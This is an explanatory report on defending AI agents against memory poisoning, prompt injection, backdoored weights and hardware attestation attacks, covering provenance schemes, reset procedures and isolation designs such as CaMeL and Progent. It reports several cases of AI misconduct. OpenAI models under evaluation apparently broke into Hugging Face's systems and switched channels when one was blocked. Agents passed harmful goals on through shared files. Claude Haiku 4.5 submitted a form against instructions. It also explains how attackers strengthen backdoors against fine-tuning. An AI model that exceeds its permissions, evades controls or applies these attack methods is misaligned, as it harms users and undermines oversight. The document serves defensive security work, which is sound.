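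The hardware can also fail. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, assumes that an attacker may control the host machine but that Intel's processor and Nvidia's GPU work as designed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail that breaks this assumption. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. SC Media reports that the attack was possible because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data produces the same encrypted text.

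The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail device cost under $1,000 and extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. An attacker with one of these keys can sign a false measurement. The researchers showed that they could run AI work outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

The attack needs physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek, so a dishonest data centre employee could use it but a stranger who can only send emails couldn't. Protection from the machine's operator is a main reason to use this hardware. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Other attacks have needed no physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection in AMD's system.

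### Attesting who wrote each memory

An agent's memory keeps changing, so it has no single approved value, and several research groups have proposed attesting each entry instead. The system records who wrote the entry and what it was based on, then uses that record to decide what the entry may influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, recommends storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed it and any later changes. The system has to record these details when the entry is written, because someone who checks later without a record can examine only the text.

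The simplest version adds a tag to each entry. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses a secret key on the server to compute the tag from the entry's text, session and time, and the agent ignores any entry without a valid tag. Sharma tested this on 15 invented questions about company policy. The tags cut the success rate from 93–100% to zero for attackers who wrote directly into the database. But attacks in which an ordinary user got the agent itself to save the false entry still succeeded 93–100% of the time, because the entry received a valid tag.

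Most of the memory attacks described earlier work in this second way, so tags alone would not have stopped them.

Sharma therefore adds a vote. The system retrieves 20 tagged entries, draws five at random, answers the question from those five, and does this five times. One false entry among the 20 has a 25% chance of being in any one draw. To win the vote it must affect at least three of the five answers, and the chance of that is at most

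$$
\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i}\approx 10.4\%
$$

The measured rate was 8.0%. In a more realistic test, where the attacker only talked to the agent, the full defence reduced the attacker's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. But three false entries raise the limit to 68.4%, and an attacker who can save one note can often save three. The method also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and it relies on a judge model to label each answer correct, malicious or neither. To label a supplier's account number, the judge would already need to have the correct one.

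#### Following a note back to its source

MemLineage also signs entries, but it adds a record of derivation. When the agent writes a new entry, the system notes which earlier entries were in the context and gives each a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much it seems to have contributed. Each entry has a risk level *r*, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside material, and a new entry *c* takes the highest level among its important sources *p*:

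$$
r(c)=\max_{p}\;\mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c)>\tau\,]\;r(p)
$$

The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. In the office, the note about the new bank account would inherit the email's risk level, and so would a monthly summary that drew on the note. The assistant could still use the summary to answer a question about printing companies, but a gate outside the model would refuse a payment to that account number.

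Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with signatures alone on three attacks. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose entries came from an unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three. These tests were scripted and used no live model, so they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-codex made the attacker's email call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

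The design's default setting is a weak point because it treats a new entry as trusted if no source's weight exceeds the threshold. Suppose a source's weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% each time the agent rewrites a note. By the fifth rewriting it is about 0.22, below a threshold of 0.3, and the warning disappears. An attack also succeeded when the agent saved a note without recording its source. Stricter settings closed these gaps, but one of them also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

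MemLineage assumes the model's weights are trustworthy. A backdoored model could write a false note from only genuine sources, and the derivation record would look clean. Memory provenance therefore depends on the rest of the manifest and on whoever approved the model.

#### Can an attacker change the label?

Louck describes three ways to "launder" untrusted material so that it looks trusted. The agent can rewrite a hostile page as its own note, a trusted tool can repeat text the attacker supplied, or the attacker can plant several entries that agree. On eight models, Louck's version of a lineage defence stopped every direct attack, but laundering succeeded 47% of the time. Making that defence refuse whenever the source was unclear stopped the rewritten notes in a smaller test, but repetition by a trusted tool still worked 74% of the time.

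In Louck's own design, anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted no matter how many times the agent or a tool rewrites it. It can lead to a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user approves that exact payment. No attack succeeded in 192 trials of each laundering method, and the system still allowed every legitimate action that had such confirmation.

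These results depend on correct labels at the start. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output gets the wrong label, although requiring two sources limits the damage. The design also controls only actions, so a false note can still mislead someone who asks the assistant a question.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that checking only the origin of user messages doesn't detect whether someone has replayed, reordered or omitted them. If the manager writes "pay the printer" and then "wait, don't", a summary containing only the first message would pass the origin check but misrepresent what the manager wants. The paper's gate requires the user's complete messages in their original order.

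#### Origin and truth

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows why a system shouldn't simply hide memories from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi added plain false statements to a standard memory test, making up 1.2% of the collection. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. A content filter that worked well against injected commands rejected none of 360 false memories.

He then ranked memories partly by origin. The product's default penalty for untrusted sources gave no measurable protection, because wording a false statement like the expected question raised its score by more than the penalty lowered it. A larger penalty helped when the correct answers came from trusted sources. When they also came from untrusted sources, the search found none of the needed evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. An office has the same problem, because real and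 false notices of a new bank account may both arrive by email. Louck's approach suits this case better, because the assistant can remember the claim and the manager can confirm it before any money moves.

The software has to enforce such rules. Leong told nine models, in the system prompt, to verify the provenance of recalled facts and to reject any that contained instructions to send data outside. The attack still succeeded 77.8% of the time.

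#### Reconstructing provenance from logs

An owner without such records might try to work out afterwards which memory caused an action. Like the monitor described earlier, a log of tool calls helps only if the agent reads its memory through a visible call. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested this on GPT-4.1. When the agent used a memory tool, the log recorded the memory being read before the leak in all 80 successful attacks, but when the harness inserted memories itself, it did so in none of 141.

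Even a complete log is poor evidence of an attack, because an assistant that looks up a colleague's address and then sends an email can leave the same trace as an attack. Across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions matched that attack pattern. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real. Adding a check for outside recipients didn't solve the problem, because it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to other companies. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter.

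Logs can still help an investigator who already knows that something went wrong. *LMLineage* (2026) records the sources of each sentence an agent produces. In a demonstration, one click on a destructive command led back to the poisoned web text behind it. Owners whose harness inserts memories automatically can log each retrieval as a separate event to close the gap that Leong found. Common monitoring standards already support this.

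## Resetting an agent after a compromise

A state reset returns every persistent part of an agent to a known-good condition. Restarting the agent or switching it to another model is quicker, but either can leave the foothold in place.

### Why a restart or a new model may not help

Restarting an agent clears its context but reloads its memory, startup files and plugins, so hostile text in a startup file, such as AgentWorm's, returns after each restart.

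Replacing the model changes only the weights. Matsuoka points out that a rule planted in memory stays there, and the new model can retrieve it. Even a model that rarely stores hostile notes, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, may follow those already in memory.

Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through the system prompt. The agents could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the memory tool was disabled, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

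Clearing an agent's memory doesn't remove a backdoor in its weights, so an owner who doesn't know where the foothold is has to reset every part of the agent.

### The reset for each part

The resets below follow Matsuoka's analysis, with examples of what an incomplete reset can miss.

| Part | Reset | What an incomplete reset can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Replace them with a known good version, identified by its hash | Quantised copies, merges and adapters made from the bad model |
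| Chat templates and loading code | Reinstall them from a trusted source | A hostile template around clean weights |
| Memory and indexed documents | Quarantine the old store and rebuild it from entries of known origin | Summaries and notes derived from a deleted entry |
| Startup files and settings | Restore signed copies from storage the agent can't change | Hooks and editor tasks in other project folders |
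| Plugins and skills | Uninstall them and rebuild the runtime, the installed harness with its libraries | Hidden skills, background services and files changed by an install script |
| Context and saved sessions | Clear the text, summaries, pending plans and saved calculations; quarantine the hostile email or page | The original email, which the agent may read again |
| Credentials and permissions | Revoke them, issue narrower ones and check the systems they reached | Stolen tokens that work without the agent |

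Plugins need the most work because their code may have changed anything the harness had permission to change. Uninstalling a plugin doesn't undo those changes or stop an attacker from using stolen credentials, as the Nx attackers did after the malicious packages were gone.

### The order of recovery

Matsuoka starts with what the agent can do, because an owner can restrict that before finding the foothold or its trigger.

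1. Cut the agent's authority and its links to other agents. The owner revokes credentials, blocks outgoing connections, makes shared storage read-only, and turns off forwarding and synchronisation. Otherwise the agent could do more damage or spread the foothold during the investigation. It is best to close all outgoing channels together. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and when one channel failed, they used another.
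2. Preserve the evidence. The owner saves the logs somewhere the agent can't reach and records hashes of the model, templates, startup files, plugins, memory and policies. Rebuilding would destroy much of this evidence, and the owner might never learn when the attack began.
3. Rebuild every part from sources the agent could not have changed. All of this has to happen before the agent goes back to work, because one old plugin could rewrite a clean startup file.
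4. Check for reinfection. The owner restarts the agent several times, lets it summarise its memory, and reconnects shared stores one at a time, looking for unexpected changes after each step. Fake passwords can help, because no legitimate task would use them. Other agents and restored backups can bring a foothold back, so a single check right after the rebuild is not enough.
5. Return permissions gradually. The office assistant might first only read mail, then draft replies, then send them with approval, and prepare payments last. If part of the foothold has survived, the assistant can then do less damage before someone notices.

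Revoking a stolen token could make Mini Shai-Hulud delete the user's files. An owner who suspects such a trap can first switch the computer off so that the malware can't run. They can then revoke the token from another machine and remove the malware's service from the disk before starting the computer normally.

### When every backup is contaminated

Suppose an AI office assistant has just paid the printing company's bill into a stranger's account. The manager finds a note with the false account number and sees that the assistant wrote it 40 days ago. The office keeps daily backups for 30 days, so every backup contains the note.

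The assistant has written 2,000 entries since then. Deleting the one note isn't enough, because the assistant may have copied the number into other notes, and the attacker may have planted false details about other suppliers. Fortunately, the system has recorded everything that was in the context when the assistant wrote each entry. These records show that:

- 1,600 entries came only from the manager's own messages and the office's accounts.
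- 250 drew directly on outside emails, attachments or web pages.
- 150 drew on one of those 250, either directly or through another note.

The manager keeps the 1,600 entries and quarantines the other 400. Checking those 400 at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, compared with 67 hours for all 2,000. She can start with the entries derived from the email that planted the false number. She also has to treat any older entry that the assistant has rewritten in the last 40 days as new.

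Without provenance, she could read all 2,000 entries and still miss a false account number, because it looks just like a real one. She could delete all 2,000, but she would lose the 1,600 good ones. Restoring a backup would bring the false note back. If the entries had no dates either, she might have to erase the whole memory.

An older backup would have given her a clean starting point, and she could then have added the 1,600 good entries. Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration, and preventing agents from deleting backups early. Lin and colleagues add that restoring an old copy must not undo later deletions or changes in access. Otherwise, the office could restore a customer's details it had agreed to erase.

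#### How far the suspicion spreads

The number of suspect entries depends heavily on how much text the assistant reads when it writes a note. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, studied this for privacy, where a user asks an agent to forget a message and everything derived from it. If a share *p* of the sources has to go, the chance that a note written from *f* sources can stay is about

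$$
(1-p)^f
$$

If 5% of the sources are suspect and a reset keeps only notes with no suspect sources, a note written from four sources has an 81% chance of being kept, but one written from 100 has only a 0.6% chance.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote memories from long conversations, and researchers then removed 1% of the messages at random. When the model had summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, 73.0% of its memories had to be removed too, compared with 3.8% when it had written from four messages at a time.

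Recording fewer sources for each note keeps more memories during removal but can miss copies. In a test with a smaller model and 35 planted secrets, Ameur and colleagues recorded only the three context items most similar to each new note. This removed 56 items instead of 526, but traces of three secrets remained in notes the method missed. In a poisoned memory, such a note could be a working foothold. Lin and colleagues describe a similar result for agents that learn new skills from earlier ones. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all.

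#### Making old copies unreadable

Ameur and colleagues also built a memory store that can erase derived notes without finding them. It encrypts each note *d* with a key computed from the keys of its sources, $p_1$ to $p_m$. In simplified form:

$$
k_d=H(k_{p_1}\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,k_{p_m}\,\|\,u_d)
$$

Here *H* is a function that is impractical to reverse, and $u_d$ is a secret value specific to the note. Once the owner destroys a source's key, nobody can compute the keys of the notes derived from it. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, as long as the backups don't contain the old keys. In a test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered none of them. When each entry had an independent key and the owner deleted only the original message, the attacker recovered information about 67 of the secrets.

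With such a store, the manager could destroy the hostile email's key and then restore any of her 30 backups. She would still have to identify that email and any other that repeated the false number. The tests used secrets rather than planted instructions, but the encryption works the same way for both.

#### Repairing the agent's work

Removing a false memory doesn't correct the answers and plans the agent based on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repair methods on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases, using GPT-4o. The paper's own method uses provenance to trace what the faulty memory affected, keeps steps that have other support, and repeats the affected steps that matter for the answer.

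| Method | Answer corrected | Harmless memories kept | Corrected cases that failed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing with provenance | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% |
| A model chooses what to repair | 77.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Erasing the whole memory | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% |
| Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% |

Erasing everything corrected fewer than half of the answers, probably because the agent also lost facts it needed. The last column shows how often a corrected case failed when the researchers reran the final request with the repaired memory. Rerunning the request is a useful check for an owner too. Repeating nearly every step of the task, instead of only the affected ones, lowered this failure rate from 26.6% to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls.

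Wang and colleagues told each method which memories were faulty, and their own method never had to quarantine a derived memory in these 150 cases. The results are therefore better evidence about correcting answers than about finding hidden copies. The method also accepts support from any memory that nobody has identified as faulty. If an attacker planted two notes and the owner found only one, the other could lead the method to keep steps that should be removed.

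### Can further training clean the weights?

Replacing a backdoored model is simple if the owner has a clean version. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model may not have one, and it would lose its fine-tuning if it started again from another model. Training the backdoor away would take less work than starting again, but it may not succeed.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a method for removing a backdoor when the model's owner doesn't know its trigger. The owner trains a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger they choose, and then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. The researchers ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

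The first round of training erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 other experiments, the original trigger now caused the second backdoor's action. In 10, the original backdoor partly survived, and in 15, it persisted. (These numbers fit a total of 100 better than 115, possibly because the second backdoor failed to install in the remaining experiments.)

The second round of training removed most of the backdoors that had survived the first, cutting the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Training the model just to do the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action worked in 14 of 18.

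An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by installing several. When a model had two to four, the first round erased only about 36% of them. Training against an unrelated backdoor then cleared 19 of 21 original backdoors.

After cleaning, the model's reply was harmless, but its intermediate layers still contained traces of the original trigger. The researchers found them by examining which words the model's calculations favoured at each layer. They didn't test whether an attacker could use the traces to restore the backdoor.

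#### Ordinary training and stronger backdoors

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where developers don't suspect a backdoor and train the model only for their own purposes. The researchers' coding agents tried to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a comment in a program triggered the backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary coding tasks and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

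They also tested backdoors that the attacker had strengthened before release. The table shows attack success rates after each stage of the developer's training. The ordinary backdoors started at 100%.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | Then after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor: after fine-tuning | Then after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
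| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors, but reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. Zhan and colleagues explain the effect of one fine-tuning step with an approximation:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}
$$

The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the model reliably gives the malicious response to the trigger. The training step has size η and changes the weights from θ to θ′. The gradients $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ measure how changing the weights would affect the backdoor loss and the loss on ordinary tasks. Training on the ordinary task strengthens the backdoor if the product of these gradients is positive and weakens it if the product is negative. Before release, the attacker therefore adjusts the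 weights to lower the backdoor loss and make the product positive.

Strengthening can make the attack easier to detect. Before the developer's training, the strengthened 7-billion-parameter model also issued the malicious command on about 5% of inputs without the trigger, so a careful tester might have noticed the attack.

More training helps little unless the examples are new. For the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, continuing to train on the same examples lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 16–17%, where it stayed. Switching to fresh examples lowered it to 2%.

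Training aimed at backdoors worked better than this ordinary training, but the Qwen3-8B experiments did not include backdoors strengthened to survive it. The researchers also knew the original triggers, so they could measure what remained. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell a model with an 8% attack success rate from a clean one. Matsuoka advises against relying on fine-tuning to clean a model, and *Sleeper Agents* supports this advice because its backdoors survived standard safety training. Replacing the weights is safer. An owner who has to keep a cleaned model should assume the backdoor may still work and limit the agent's access.

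### Routine resets and short-lived agents

An owner can also reset an agent on a schedule, without waiting for signs of an attack. If the office restored its assistant from an approved copy every Sunday, a planted note could last no more than a week. A planted rule triggered by an event six weeks away would be erased before it took effect. A short-lived agent takes this further by starting each task from the approved copy and keeping nothing afterwards. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm this way.

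Routine resets can remove a foothold that nobody has found, but not one that is in the approved copy. If the model in that copy has a backdoor, each Sunday's reset would restore the backdoor. Resets also leave hostile material outside the agent in place, so the assistant could read the same email on Monday and save the same false note again.

The main drawback of a reset is the loss of useful memory. Ameur and colleagues asked a model questions about past conversations and scored how closely its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 27.8 with all its derived memories and 2.0 with none left. Wang and colleagues used 50 tasks that depended on learned procedures, and after the memory was erased, only 6% of answers were correct. Both tests used tasks that depend on memory, so a coding agent that can find most of what it needs in the project files would probably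 lose less.

An owner can estimate in advance how much a reset would reduce an agent's performance by giving the agent the same tasks with and without its memory. Lin and colleagues recommend this comparison for judging memory controls. If the results are similar, frequent resets will have little effect on the agent's performance.

Rebuilding an agent's memories from the original messages can recover much of the performance lost by deleting them. When Ameur and colleagues removed 1% of the messages and everything derived from them, the score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. It returned to 27.9 after the model wrote new memories from the remaining messages. An owner who keeps the original messages where the agent can't change them can therefore replace its memories, but must first remove any hostile messages.

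Writing notes from four messages at a time prevented most of the loss, with the score falling only from 31.8 to 30.7. But the model copied 68 of 71 planted secrets word for word into these notes, compared with 60 when it summarised whole sessions. Short notes are easier to clean up but may preserve an attacker's text more accurately.

For the office assistant, full weekly resets would probably be too disruptive. The manager could instead keep a short list of confirmed facts, such as suppliers' account numbers, through every reset. Notes based on outside material could expire after two weeks unless she confirms them. She would occasionally have to repeat something to the assistant. A false account number could still do harm during those two weeks, but it would not stay in memory for 40 days.

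## Isolation of data, tools and agents

A foothold can do harm before anyone resets the agent. Isolation reduces that harm by limiting, from outside the model, what the agent can read, change or contact. If the office's payment program accepts only account numbers the manager has confirmed, it will not pay a false account even if nobody has found the planted note.

Such limits work only if the agent can't change them. Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted writer of code, whose output other software must check before running it. For example, a tool broker is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed tool call by fixed rules. If those rules are in a file that the agent can edit, a hostile plugin could rewrite them.

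### Five boundaries

**Files and processes.** A sandbox limits which files an agent's tools can change and which programs they can run. It can stop a malicious plugin from altering other projects, and OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm from changing the real startup file. But a sandbox doesn't prevent a backdoored or misled model from misusing a tool it is allowed to use. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox permits outgoing email, so a hostile instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message.

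**Network access.** If an agent can contact only a few approved addresses, a backdoor like SilentCall's can't upload passwords to an attacker's server, but the backdoor stays in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum describes a looser control that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. It does this because an attacker can hide stolen data in a newly made address. Neither control stops a poisoned agent from deleting local files or leaking data through an approved service.

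**Credentials.** Some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and some tools let users grant access for one task at a time. Withholding an account's credentials protects that account from any foothold in the agent, including a backdoor. But an assistant that pays invoices needs payment access, so a false account number in its memory can still misdirect money.

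**What enters the context.** The harness can restrict what the model reads, for example to emails from known suppliers. A stranger then can't plant a note by email or send the phrase that triggers a backdoor, but an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox still can. The restriction also doesn't affect rules already in the weights or startup files, which may need only a date to activate.

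Keeping separate memories for different users, tasks and agents prevents one poisoned note from affecting all of them. In the research-agent example, the second employee's ticket triggered a note planted during a colleague's work. Separate memories would have protected the second employee, but the colleague's memory would still contain the note. Separate memories also don't protect against a hostile plugin or backdoored model that all the agents use.

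### How memory reopens a closed boundary

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both depended on an agent having private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel in the same session. Security practitioners call this combination the lethal trifecta. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should have all three at once.

Suppose the office follows this advice by splitting the work into two sessions. The morning session reads outside email but can't open the accounts or send anything. The afternoon session can open the accounts and make payments but reads no outside email. When the morning session ends, the harness discards its context, so a hostile email can't reach the afternoon session.

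Now suppose the two sessions share a memory. The morning session saves the false account number, and the afternoon session loads it along with the genuine notes. The afternoon session has untrusted content in its context even though it never opened an email. A shared folder can have the same effect.

The office therefore has to treat the morning session's notes as untrusted. It could give each session its own memory, or use provenance records to hold back payments that are based on an email, as in Louck's design.

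### Separating the reader from the actor

A developer can also separate models instead of sessions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), Willison proposed using one model that can act and another that reads untrusted text. Willison's later article, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, quotes the principle behind such designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

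The acting model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives the contents of an email or web page. The reading model, which has no tools, processes those contents. Ordinary software stores its summary of an email under a label. The acting model can use that label to have the software show the summary to the user, without receiving the text itself. A hostile email can make the summary false, but it can't make the acting model choose another tool.

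This still leaves a way to steal data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the reading model return a different address, and the acting model will send the document there even though the plan hasn't changed.

### CaMeL on an email request

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds checks on the data that passes between the two models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

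1. The acting model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the last email, asks the reading model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email with a tag that records its source and who may read it.
3. The reading model finds an address in the email and returns it in a fixed format. The interpreter also tags the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
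4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks its policy. It sends the message if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses and otherwise asks the user.

If the email tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. If the email contains an attacker's address in place of Bob's, the check in step 4 catches it, unless the user approves the address by mistake. Users who receive too many approval requests may start to approve them without looking.

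CaMeL protects against hostile data, but it trusts the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A hostile startup file that enters the system prompt could therefore change the plan. So could a backdoor in the acting model, although the policy might still block the resulting tool call. If the developer tags memory as a trusted source, the false account number in a poisoned memory passes the check.

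The main drawback of isolation is that it makes agents less useful. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or about 30%. In the paper's main comparison, which did not include CaMeL, an agent with no defence completed 70%.

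CaMeL has particular trouble with requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the acting model would have to read the list to plan the steps, which it isn't allowed to do.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an ordinary agent read untrusted text but puts a broker between the agent and its tools. The broker applies rules that allow or forbid a tool and can also restrict its arguments. For example, one rule might allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the broker blocks any call that no rule allows.

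Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first policy from this request alone, allowing the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the model proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read those messages and post to Slack.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the two policies. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the old policy *P* allows, the broker accepts the new policy *P′* automatically only when

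$$
A(P')\subseteq A(P)
$$

This means the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. Here the user approves the Slack tools. If a recent message then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try, but no rule allows it to send email. An attacker might also trick the model that writes the policies into adding the email tool, but the solver would detect the wider permission and require approval.

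Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, with little loss of usefulness, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. In these tests, the system automatically approved every wider policy to imitate a careless user, so the results depended on a model writing sensible policies, not on the approval requirement. When a person reviewed the policies in the AgentDojo test, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the extra work may be acceptable.

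Progent can't stop harm that the rules allow. If a rule permits payments to the printing company but doesn't specify the account, a payment to the planted account will go through. Progent also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so an attacker could still make it recommend a product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The version of Progent that needs no changes to the agent can't control the agent's built-in tools.

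### Newer designs

Several designs from 2026 address particular weaknesses in CaMeL. CaMeLoT checks the acting model's whole plan before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is

$$
\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{send money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\lor\text{amount tainted})\bigr)
$$

**AG** means that the rule must hold at every point on every path through the plan. The rule allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, which the model can use to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

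A team of agents can leak data even when each agent is isolated. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team in which one agent searched a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL, but the team still leaked data about job applicants to an outside address. The coordinator had put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and followed a hostile instruction in it. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

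Agents that operate a screen are harder to fit into this design, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the acting model write a plan in advance, with about 40 branches for what might appear. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice that the agent planned to close.

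SecureClaw also keeps private data away from the agent. When the office assistant opens an invoice, a gateway stores the document and gives the agent a reference, such as INV_42, and a short summary. The agent can propose sending INV_42 to someone, but only a separate program, the executor, can fetch and send the document. The executor first checks that the policy has approved this exact request, including the recipient.

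SecureClaw also keeps raw private data out of memory. In Ma and Schmid's tests, private data reached shared memory in 51.6% of cases without a defence and in none with SecureClaw. Faramesh, another defence they tested, blocked every attack on ASB, but private data still reached shared memory in 51.6% of cases. Controlling an agent's actions may therefore do nothing to stop private data from spreading between agents. SecureClaw's summaries still release some information, and the system can't determine whether an action its policy allows is what the user wanted.

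### Security and lost usefulness

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using attacks that another model kept revising. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used a smaller set of newly generated attacks. The table compares their results with those already described.

| Defence | Test | Attack success without → with defence | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
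| CaMeL | Ma and Schmid | Not given → 0% | About 30% of ordinary tasks completed |
| CaMeL | *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% of tasks completed |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | Up to 7 percentage points lost across the models tested |
| multi-CaMeL | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% → 0.0% | Some loss, smaller with stronger models |
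| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid, AgentDojo | 31.5% → 0.6% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8% |

The models and attacks differed between rows, so the rows don't give a fair ranking. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, giving each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL had already reduced attack success to 0.2%, so the further gain from multi-CaMeL was small. The figures in *The Devil is in the Context* are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases and perhaps only one successful attack on CaMeL.

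AutoDojo gives a better comparison because it tested all the defences under the same conditions. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Its restrictions may be acceptable for an agent that handles a few fixed tasks, such as paying regular suppliers. Progent is probably a better fit for a general office assistant, as long as someone writes strict rules for payments.

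Adaptive attackers have broken many filters that looked strong in their original tests, so a good result in a single test doesn't show that a filter is secure. One such result is in *The Devil is in the Context*, where the PromptArmor filter allowed 7.5% of attacks and the agent completed 90% of tasks.

Users can also make attacks harder by giving more specific requests. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard attack worked 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and 43% to 64% of the time when the request was more specific. For example, "Pay 400 euros to the printer's saved account" is safer than "do whatever this email asks", as long as the saved account is correct.

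### Why a written instruction is not a boundary

An instruction such as "do not use the internet", or "never delete files" in a startup file, is only text, and the model might not follow it. Explicit warnings didn't reliably stop AgentWorm, and a backdoored model may ignore an instruction when the backdoor's trigger appears.

The instruction can also be wrong about the agent's surroundings. In one group of Anthropic tests, Claude read in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite an instruction to stop before that step. A network block would have prevented the connection, and a tool without a submit function would have prevented the submission, whatever the model believed or decided.

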